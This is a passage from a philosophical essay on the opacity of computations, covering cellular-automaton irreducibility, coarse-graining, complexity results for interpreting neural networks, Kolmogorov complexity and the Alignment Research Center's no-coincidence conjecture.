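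Søgaard adds that people should ask what they are comparing networks with, and thinks networks are less opaque than doctors. Suppose that, by chance, every patient with sleep apnoea whom a doctor has treated also had bushy eyebrows. The doctor may now be biased towards diagnosing sleep apnoea in people with bushy eyebrows without realising it, and nobody can inspect the doctor's reasoning to find out. An engineer, however, can in principle print out every computation in a network. But Susan has more or less a complete printout, and it wasn't enough for her.

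### Whether difficulty covers the impossible

Some definitions of opacity do not allow for degrees. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, call an algorithm opaque to anyone who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. A face-recognition network is then equally opaque to someone who lacks only the list of training photos and to someone who knows nothing about the network. A graded definition can distinguish these two cases, but it is less clear whether it can also distinguish processes that are very hard to understand from those that nobody could ever understand.

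Opacity can be modelled using a fixed list of questions about a process, mostly about what would happen if something changed. Let U(b) be the share of these questions that a competent scientist could answer correctly with a budget of b. The lower U(b) is, the more opaque the process is at that budget. Suppose two processes both score 0.1 today, but as the budget grows, the first score rises to 1 and the second levels off at 0.6. The processes are equally opaque now, but the opacity of the first is pragmatic, while that of the second is partly ontological, since a scientist could not answer the remaining 40% of the questions with any budget.

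So a graded view can treat processes that are beyond understanding as cases where U(b) never reaches 1. Beisbart leaves room for this by describing opaque things as "difficult, if not impossible" to know and understand. However, the official definition concerns only how difficult the process is for scientists who have just run it, which doesn't settle where the curve levels off. Finding that out takes a separate argument about the process, like the one from the Bell inequality. The graded view therefore supplements the distinction between pragmatic and ontological opacity but can't replace it.

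### What understanding costs

Susan's case is a problem for the simple cost view, because she has finished her survey and still doesn't understand the simulation. If Beisbart is right about her, unlimited resources for following steps would not produce understanding.

A defender of the cost view can reply that understanding a process also takes time and effort, usually more than checking it does. Anyone who can check a step must know the rule behind it, so Susan could change one value and work out everything that follows. The obstacle would then be the time this takes, which might be very long. Beisbart partly supports this reply, counting an inference as difficult if it needs a lot of processor time.

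The computing time required can be extremely long. Suppose Susan wants to know how 20 settings in HadCM3 affect the sea level, and each can be low, normal or high. Changing one setting at a time from normal takes 40 further runs. At 220 days each, that is about 24 years of processor time, which 40 processors could get through in 220 days. But the settings may affect one another, and trying every combination would take 3²⁰ runs, or about 3.5 billion. To find all the ways of getting 0.32 metres, she might have to search a large share of them.

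This reply is convincing for any question Susan could answer with another run. It is weaker for the other things she lacks, because 3.5 billion runs might only give her a longer list of facts. The pendulum formula is better than a list because it covers every length in one line. Susan could pay people to look for a similar formula for HadCM3, but, as with the elliptic-curve seeds, nobody could tell her in advance what the search would cost or whether such a formula exists.

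## Does every process have a shortcut?

The pendulum formula is a shortcut, a way to learn what a process will do, or why, in far fewer steps than the process itself takes. If every process had one, we could hope to understand any opaque computation by searching hard enough. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2019) suspects that many processes have none. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict what it will do using much less computation than running it.

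The usual examples are elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest programs studied. They start with a row of cells, each black or white. A rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and applying the rule repeatedly produces one row after another. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule's number comes from reading its eight new colours as a binary number, with 1 for black. For Rule 30, they are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

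### Rule 90 at step 1,000

In Rule 90, a cell is black in the next row if exactly one of its two neighbours is black in the current row, and white otherwise. Suppose the first row has a single black cell, at position 0. The second row has black cells at −1 and 1. In the third row, the cell at 0 stays white because both its neighbours were black, and the only black cells are at −2 and 2.

The shortcut is to count the routes that lead from the first black cell to position x in t steps, where each step goes one place left or right. To end at x, (t + x)/2 of the steps have to go right, so the number of routes is the binomial coefficient "t choose (t + x)/2". Each route reverses the colour of the cell at x once, so the cell is black if the number of routes is odd. If t + x is odd, no route ends at x and the cell is white.

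For the centre cell at step 1,000, the binomial coefficient is 1,000 choose 500, which has 300 digits. There is no need to calculate it, because "n choose k" is odd exactly when n has a binary 1 everywhere that k has one. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 500 is 0111110100. The second number has ones in the sixth and eighth places from the left, where the first has zeros, so the coefficient is even and the cell is white. The cell 24 places to the right is black, because (1,000 + 24)/2 is 512, whose only binary 1 matches one in 1,000. Simulating the first 1,000 steps takes about a million cell updates, while the formula takes ten digit comparisons.

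A process can have a shortcut even if its output looks less orderly than Rule 90's nested pattern. Wolfram's example is the powers of 3 written in base 6, one to a row. A cellular automaton with six colours produces the same rows, which look disorderly. Reaching the 1,000th power by repeatedly multiplying by 3 takes 999 multiplications, while repeated squaring (3², 3⁴, 3⁸ and so on) takes only 14.

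### Rule 30 and its prizes

In Rule 30, a cell's new colour is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2, where p, q and r are the current colours of the left, middle and right cells, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The first three terms alone give Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like Rule 90's. When qr is added, a single black cell grows into a pattern whose centre column looks random. Of the first billion cells in that column, 500,025,038 are black, about what one would expect from tossing a coin.

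In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps. The third question concerns irreducibility. Simulation takes about n² updates, and Wolfram expects that this can be reduced somewhat, so a method counts as a shortcut only if it takes fewer than about n steps. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of an independent research project.

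Mathematicians have some partial results. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can settle on one colour forever if the first row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. The next case, a column that ends up alternating between black and white, is still open. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that black and white are equally likely at every step if the first row is random, but the proof doesn't apply to a first row with a single black cell.

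Another result rules out the simplest kind of shortcut. In the column next to the centre of Rule 150, the colour of the nth cell depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. A machine that reads the digits of n from right to left can check this with four states. According to *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), any machine of this kind that generates Rule 30's centre column needs at least 8,191 states. A larger machine or a different kind of formula could still generate the column.

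Some parts of Rule 30's pattern have shortcuts. According to *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*, the colours along any diagonal parallel to the right edge repeat in a cycle whose length is a power of 2. It therefore takes little work to find the colour of a cell near that edge after a trillion steps. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) constructs a polynomial for each diagonal, but the polynomials quickly become unwieldy, with a degree of 17,710 at depth 20. The 54th diagonal repeats only every 4,194,304 rows, and the centre column crosses a deeper diagonal at every step.

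The claim that Rule 30 is irreducible is still a conjecture. Wolfram has looked for regularities in the centre column with statistical tests and neural networks and found none, but failed searches are weak evidence that no shortcut exists. For example, until the 1990s people assumed that computing the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute it without them, although it still takes at least about n steps.

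### What people have proved

It is easier to prove that no single shortcut works for every process. Suppose a program S could predict, in far fewer than t steps, whether any given program would print 0 or 1 by step t. Someone could then write a new program that uses S to predict what the new program itself will print, then prints the opposite before step t. S would be wrong about this program, so S cannot exist. Hartmanis and Stearns used an argument of this kind in 1965 to prove that some problems need more time than others. We can't tell from this argument which ordinary processes lack a shortcut, because it relies on a contrived program.

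Rule 110 is a simpler process with a similar difficulty. Small patterns move through its rows and collide, and the right arrangement of them in the first row can make Rule 110 carry out any computation that a computer can. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) reproduces Rule 110 by alternating three even simpler rules along the row, each trivial on its own. Understanding every part of a process therefore doesn't guarantee a shortcut for the whole.

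In 2006 Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is "P-complete". P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. A P-complete problem is as hard as any in P, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. So if many processors working in parallel could skip nearly all of Rule 110's steps, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

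The result also doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as a method that takes half as many steps. It concerns prediction from any first row, including rows designed to encode a difficult computation. Prediction from a particular first row may be easy. If the first row is all white, for example, every later row is white as well.

### Bedau's weak emergence

In a 1997 paper, the philosopher Mark Bedau called a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's starting state and small-scale rules, but only by simulation. A likely example comes from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A five-cell pattern called the R-pentomino grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. People learned this number by running the pattern, and nobody knows another way to derive it.

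Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires that no derivation shorter than simulation exists, not merely that nobody has found one. Weak emergence is therefore a fact about the system, or agent-independent in Alvarado's terms, and even a cleverer observer would have to run the simulation.

Irreducibility still falls short of ontological opacity. Laplace's demon could follow every step of the R-pentomino, and an ordinary phone can compute them all in a moment. An irreducible process can be predicted only by simulating it faster than it happens. A computer that runs ten times as fast as the process can simulate ten days in one, which gives nine days' warning, and no better theory could greatly increase that. This limit could make the process opaque on Schliesser's definition, which has a deadline, even if anyone could reconstruct every step afterwards.

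### Looking at blocks of cells

A forecaster seldom needs to predict every detail. Weather forecasts give the temperature of a city but not the speed of each molecule in its air. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to find similar large-scale descriptions of all 256 elementary rules.

Their method, called coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and gives each block a single new colour. They then look for a new rule that works on the blocks. Starting from the coloured blocks, one step of the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then colouring the blocks. The coarse-graining succeeds only if this is true for every possible first row. The new rule then predicts the colours of the blocks exactly, however long the process runs.

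Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. Every three steps of Rule 146, the blocks change by one step of Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Black regions therefore lose one block from each end every three steps. We can then predict, without running Rule 146, that a solid run of 30 black cells that exactly fills ten blocks will have no all-black blocks left after 15 steps.

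This loses every detail smaller than a block. Under Rule 146, changing a few cells in the first row can affect the full pattern over an ever wider area. But if the change leaves the colours of the blocks in the first row the same, it can never alter the colours of later blocks. In other cases, the lost detail has no lasting effect even on the full pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld call lost detail relevant if it has a lasting effect on the full pattern, and irrelevant otherwise.

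They managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. The result is weaker than this number suggests, because some of the coarse-grained descriptions are nearly empty. In Rule 110, for example, the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the first row. If a block of five cells counts as black when it contains this sequence and white otherwise, every block is white after the first step. The prediction that the blocks will stay white is always correct, but it gives almost no information about what Rule 110 does.

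Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has more useful examples. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves forward if the space ahead is empty. A block of two cells can be empty, half full or full, and a rule that treats these states as three colours describes open road, moving traffic and jams without following individual cars. Israeli and Goldenfeld also coarse-grained an automaton with 14 colours that, like Rule 110, can carry out any computation. Its designers left parts of the rule open, and for one way of filling them in, the coarse-grained description tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them.

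The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspected that larger blocks would work. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a faster search and tried every two-colour description with blocks of up to seven cells, a task that would have taken the old method about 10²⁷ years. They found none that worked for these 16 rules, and it is still not known whether one exists. The trick that worked for Rule 110 can't work for Rule 30, because every finite sequence of cells can appear in Rule 30's later rows.

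These searches required an exact description, but most large-scale theories in science are approximate. For example, the prediction that about half of the cells in Rule 30's centre column will be black has held for a billion steps, although nobody has proved that it will continue to hold.

Whether a process has a shortcut therefore depends partly on the question. Predicting the colour of one particular cell in Rule 146 may require running the whole process, but Rule 128 can be used to predict when a large black region will disappear. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that computational irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because physicists mostly ask the second sort of question. To show that nobody can understand a process, a proof of irreducibility would thus have to cover the questions that matter to the responsible agent.

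### Wolfram on trained networks

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued that neural networks work by irreducible computation, and that people therefore cannot expect a general explanation of how they work. The evidence comes from systems much simpler than real networks. In one experiment, each position in a grid could use either of two cellular automaton rules, Rule 4 or Rule 146, and the aim was to make the pattern from a single black cell survive for exactly 50 steps. A program switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

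The program reached the target, and different runs found different solutions. Some were simple, but most were complicated arrangements with no visible mechanism. A person could easily design a simple solution by placing a single instance of the second rule in the right position, but the program didn't normally find it. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated behaviour that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism as an engineer would. The process is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

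There seems to be good reason to doubt that trained networks will be readable all the way through, because training rewards correct answers without favouring methods that people can follow. Wolfram also thinks that making networks understandable would mean restricting them to reducible computation, and that they would lose much of their power as a result.

But the experiments do not show that the trained systems are irreducible. Wolfram infers irreducibility largely from how complicated they look, and the powers of 3 in base 6 look complicated too. Rule 146, one of the two rules in the grid, has a simple description in blocks of three when it runs on its own. Mixing it with another rule may destroy that description, but a picture of the grid can't show whether it does.

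I think the best reply is that explaining a network is usually more like finding Rule 128 than like predicting every cell of Rule 146. The researchers behind the X-ray networks wanted to know which features of an image revealed a patient's race, not what each neuron would do. A network that works on new images must be responding to something they share with the training images, so researchers have a regularity to look for, though it may not match any concept people already have. Similarly, a builder who can't explain the wall's pattern may still be able to say why it stands up and which stones support the rest.

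Much of the small-scale detail in networks also seems irrelevant in Israeli and Goldenfeld's sense. Wolfram found that a small network still computed roughly the right function when its weights could take only a limited set of values. Søgaard noted that networks can also lose most of their weights and still perform well. If most of the detail can change without much effect on the answers, a description that leaves it out might still be accurate.

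Wolfram accepts part of this reply. Irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", such as the diagonals near the edge of Rule 30, and people may be able to build explanations from them. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (September 2026), he wrote that language models represent mathematical ideas in a way that "we don't yet scientifically understand". This is a passing remark, but the word "yet" allows for more progress than the 2024 essay seems to.

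A harder problem is that these pockets may not contain answers to the questions people ask. Networks tend to improve along smooth curves during training, which Wolfram counts as a regularity, but those curves don't explain how a network reaches a diagnosis. A shortcut for predicting a network may not explain it either. Companies often train a small network to imitate a large one. The small network can predict the large one's answers with less computation, but it may be just as hard to understand. Even where a short explanation exists, finding it could be extremely hard.

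We can't tell from Wolfram's general argument, or from the reply to it, how much of a given network has a useful large-scale description. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search rule by rule, and found that rules 146 and 30, whose patterns both look random, behaved quite differently when they tried to simplify them. Researchers also have to examine networks one at a time, and in some small ones they have already found algorithms that people can read.

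## Can a cost be so high that it amounts to impossibility?

A network may have a short explanation that would take more computation to find than anyone has. Because the amount needed is finite, the budget test classifies such a network as pragmatically opaque, even if the search would take longer than the sun will last. Computational complexity theory studies how much computation tasks need, but it mostly concerns how fast that amount grows as a task gets bigger, rather than the amount needed for any single task.

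Problems in P, the class discussed earlier in connection with Rule 110, can be solved in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³ for a task of size n. An exponential number of steps grows by a constant factor each time n increases by one. For example, 2ⁿ doubles. The table shows how long each would take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
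|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under a millisecond | under a millisecond | under a millisecond |
| 50 | under a millisecond | under a millisecond | 13 days |
| 100 | under a millisecond | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 1 second | over 10²⁸⁴ years |

These labels describe how the number of steps grows with n, so they can mislead about a particular case. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but already hopeless when n is 10, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps finishes in about a second when n is 30.

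### NP-hard problems

Suppose a school wants to fit 100 exams into 10 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. Anyone can quickly check a finished timetable student by student. Finding one may be much harder, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the exams and every known method requires an enormous search in some cases.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution, such as a timetable, in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for solving it would give a polynomial method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP, which means that no polynomial method exists for any NP-hard problem. Nobody had proved this by late November 2026, and most hardness results about networks depend on it or on a stronger assumption. Even a proof would rule out only polynomial methods, so the time needed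 could still grow more slowly than 2ⁿ.

NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P is not NP, every method must be slow on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but those instances may not be the ones people meet in practice. For example, if each exam at the school shares students with at most nine others, ten slots are always enough, however many exams there are. The school can schedule the exams one at a time, putting each in a slot that contains none of those nine.

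### Explaining a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to explain a model's decision about one case. Its example is a journal that lets a machine reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for the smallest set of the paper's features that guarantees rejection regardless of the others. The author might also ask how many possible papers with certain features the machine would accept.

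They compared three kinds of model whose output is yes or no. A decision diagram generalises a decision tree. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, and a multilayer network has further layers of neurons between the input and the output.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
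| Smallest set of facts | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number accepted | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are in NP. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions.

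The results fit the common belief that multilayer networks are harder to explain than simpler models. But the perceptron's entry in the last row shows that a question about a transparent model can still be hard to compute. A bank that awards points for 30 facts about a customer and lends to anyone with at least 50 points is using a perceptron, and most people would call its rule transparent. Counting the combinations of facts that such a rule accepts is #P-complete in general. The count is easy if each fact is worth a whole number of points from 1 to 10, because a running tally of how many combinations give each total needs about 9,000 updates instead of a billion separate checks. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right measure of interpretability.

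### Finding the neurons responsible

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by identifying the computations its parts perform, and its questions concern neurons as well as inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard many of these questions are for multilayer networks. In this field, a circuit is a subset of the network's neurons together with their connections.

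A circuit is sufficient if it gives the network's answer with the other neurons switched off. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so researchers look for a small circuit. Checking one candidate on one image is quick, but a network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. A computer checking a billion sets a second would need about 8 million years to try them all.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this search are NP-hard, and that using a network with few layers does not remove the difficulty. For many of their questions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even an approximate answer, whether that means a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one or within whatever percentage the user asks for. Methods that only have to be right with high probability face similar barriers.

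Other questions are easy to answer. To find neurons that respond strongly to pictures of dogs and weakly to other pictures, researchers only need to run the network once on each picture in their collection.

They can also quickly find a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is essential. They put the neurons in order and test circuits made of the first m. The circuit fails with no neurons and works with all of them. By repeatedly testing the midpoint between a failure and a success, they find a value of m where the first m neurons work and the first m − 1 do not. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The last neuron in the resulting circuit is essential to it, but the circuit might contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

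The difficulty of finding a circuit also depends on how many inputs it has to cover. Adolfi and colleagues show that a circuit that matches the network on every possible input can be harder to find than one that matches it only on certain known inputs. They think this helps explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that seems right and later discover that it behaves differently from the network on other inputs.

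### What solvers manage in practice

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested circuits from small image networks. The usual method finds a circuit by removing one part of the network at a time and leaving it out if the answers on sample images stay close enough to the original answers. Depending on the set of images, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the resulting circuits still matched the full network under every small change to the images.

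Hadad and colleagues then replaced the sample images with a verifier, a program that proves a statement about every input in a continuous range. All of the new circuits matched the network throughout the range and were only slightly larger. On one set of small photographs, for example, they had 19 parts on average instead of 16. Each circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, up from under a second, and another kind of guarantee took up to 90 minutes.

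They also searched for the smallest possible circuits. Their method finds groups of parts such that every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each group. A faithful circuit therefore cannot be smaller than the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from every group. Finding the size of that set is an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers can often do it. In some runs the method found a faithful circuit of exactly this size, which proved that no smaller one existed.

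This is good evidence that NP-hardness does not stop people from explaining particular networks, but weaker evidence about large ones, because verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The results also guarantee only that a circuit matches the network, which does not ensure that anyone understands what the circuit does.

The amount of structure in a model can matter more than the number of inputs. Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that checking whether a system could do without a given input is coNP-complete. A single pair of cases can show that the input matters, but if P is not NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always establish that it doesn't.

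Simas carried out a complete check of a program that recognises handwritten digits. The program divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values, which gives about 4.3 billion possible images. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every answer, but doing so for all possible images took 15. Simas did not have to check every image individually because the program was a decision tree. Its branches sort the images into groups, and every image in a group gets the same answer, so comparing the groups was enough. A neural network doesn't come with such groups, so someone would have to find them first.

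### Whether the cost belongs to the process

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) describes a hardness that is "intrinsic and irreducible" and would remain even if researchers overcame every other obstacle. If such costs belong to a process, then high cost could be a form of ontological opacity.

NP-hardness can't establish that a cost amounts to impossibility for a single network, because it applies to questions about infinite classes of networks. For one yes-or-no question about one network, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, though it may be hard to know which. A better candidate for a cost that belongs to the network is the length of the shortest proof of the right answer. That length is definite, but it depends on which axioms people accept, since a new axiom can make some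 proofs much shorter.

Solving a finite problem can still require an astronomically large circuit. The computer scientists Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that, for a particular language of logic, an electronic circuit that can decide the truth of every sentence of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ components. Even if each component were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe. Their proof doesn't assume that P is different from NP.

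The Stockmeyer–Meyer bound is probably the clearest case of a cost that amounts to an impossibility. Laplace's demon could do the required computation, but only if it could compute without using matter or energy. The fundamental opacity of velocities in Bohmian mechanics similarly depends on the assumption that every knower gets its information by physical means. If every knower must also compute by physical means, a large enough cost would put some answers beyond all of them. However, nobody has proved a bound of this size for explaining a trained network. The Stockmeyer–Meyer bound also applies to a device that handles every sentence, not to the difficulty of any single sentence.

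Some problems about programs can't be solved with any amount of computation, but this limit doesn't apply to trained networks. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A network that classifies images always stops after a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could answer any question about its outputs by trying every input. The same is true of a language model if its text has a maximum length.

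But a network that takes black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Trying every picture is therefore physically impossible, even though the network is tiny by modern standards. Any feasible method has to use the network's structure to rule out most cases at once, as the verifiers do.

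### Most things have no short description

A feasible method needs some structure to use, and most mathematical objects have very little. A standard measure of structure is Kolmogorov complexity, which *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies to explanations of AI systems. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print 01 half a million times, but almost certainly no very short program can print the results of a particular series of a million coin tosses.

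A counting argument shows why. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1,

and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. With k = 20, this is fewer than one in a million.

The same argument applies to rules. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts amounts to a list of about a billion answers. Nearly all such lists have no description much shorter than the list itself, so a rule picked at random would almost certainly have no pattern to explain.

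Training doesn't pick rules at random, so a trained network can have a short description. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program with the rules of the games and the training method, plus the random numbers used in training, would reproduce all of AlphaZero's weights. Its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is therefore low. But repeating the training would not show why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. Conversely, a string of coin tosses has no short description, but "it's random" covers everything important about it.

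So Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how well people could understand a network. It also sets a minimum length only for perfect explanations. According to *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), an explanation that exactly reproduces a set of probabilities cannot be shorter than their Kolmogorov complexity, but this argument does not show how much less accurate predictions become as explanations get shorter. A slightly wrong explanation might be far shorter.

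### Chaitin's limit

Even when a long string has no short description, people usually can't prove it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that every consistent set of axioms has a limit, and no one can use the axioms to prove that a particular string's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest description) exceeds that limit.

Suppose a program of 10,000 bits can go through every possible proof from the axioms, one after another. We extend it to stop at the first proof that some string has a complexity above 1,000,000 bits, and to print that string. If it found such a proof, a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed a string that, according to the proof, needs a program of more than a million. The axioms would have proved something false, so if they prove only truths about such programs, the search never ends.

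Yet someone who tosses a coin 1,000,100 times can be almost certain of getting a string with a complexity above 1,000,000, because fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ strings of that length has a lower complexity. They just can't prove it for the particular string they got.

The budget test had a similar asymmetry. People can show that a network has a short description by finding one, but for a large enough network they cannot prove that none exists. This limit applies to descriptions that may take any amount of time to run. If a description must produce its result within a deadline, a computer could check whether a short one exists by running every short program until the deadline, though the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the programs.

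### Short recipes that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short string of random bits, called a seed, into a much longer string that looks random. A good generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte of output in which no feasible test can find a pattern. The generator and seed together are a very short description of that output, but someone without the seed may have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷, to find it.

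An AI model could trace the elliptic-curve seeds because they came from a weak generator that started from the clock time. With a strong generator and a properly random starting point, knowing the method would not have helped.

The same output can thus be fully transparent to one person and hopelessly opaque to another who lacks only the 256-bit seed. The cost lies in recovering the seed from the output, which someone who wrote the seed down never has to do, so it is hard to attribute that cost to the process itself. Similar techniques could probably hide a function in a network's weights.

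Good generators can exist only if P is different from NP, because otherwise a polynomial-time method could find the seed. Cryptographers rely on many generators that nobody has broken, but they have not proved any of them secure.

### A conjecture that coincidences have reasons

The Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, is optimistic about how much structure there is to find. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. In 2025, Eric Neyman proposed a precise version of this principle in the center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

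The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, built from logic gates, that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. A circuit is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have none, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and its structure makes the reason obvious.

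The conjecture is that there is a verifier, a program that reads a circuit and a piece of advice and accepts or rejects them in polynomial time. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, but for 99% of random circuits no advice does. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this surprising property has some feature that can be pointed out in a reasonably short text, so no regularity of this kind is a brute fact.

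The advice doesn't have to be a proof. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Allowing some mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker. For example, a circuit might leave its first ten bits unchanged and scramble the other twenty. A random circuit of this kind has the property about 37% of the time, so the verifier can treat the unchanged bits as reason enough to accept the circuit, though it will sometimes be wrong.

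Neyman first considered a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 for every input. A verifier could detect this by trying a few random inputs, without advice and without looking at the circuit's structure. The final version makes detection by sampling harder because counterexamples can be too rare to find that way. Neyman accepts that some other trick might make the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason.

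ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network's behaviour is a similar coincidence. A network with random weights would almost never predict a patient's race from an X-ray, so if surprising behaviour always has a structural reason, there must be a structural reason why the networks of Gichoya and colleagues can.

People might still be unable to understand the reason. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to humans, but useful because a computer could read it. Suppose that a model causes a disaster only if three independent things happen, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who only ran the model would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one disaster. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply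 the results. An explanation like this could make a network safer while leaving it epistemically opaque to every human.

The conjecture also does not imply that anyone can find the advice. For example, a generator's seed is excellent advice, but finding it may be infeasible. ARC therefore hopes to record a network's structure as training creates it, instead of working backwards from the finished weights. In one version of the plan, finding the explanation would take at most a constant multiple of the training time.

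### Where the conjecture stands

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Neyman expects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove it, because they could not rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a further unproved assumption, a slightly weaker form implies much stronger ones. The Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while.

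The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on estimating how networks behave without assuming that sample runs are representative. By 2026 it had an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. But random networks are the easier case, because training has added no structure to them. An ARC researcher admits in the 2026 update that, in its work on finding the structure behind surprising behaviour, the organisation does not fully understand even one non-trivial example.

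In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that everything computers do has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for networks is tractable. He estimates an overall chance of about 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant.

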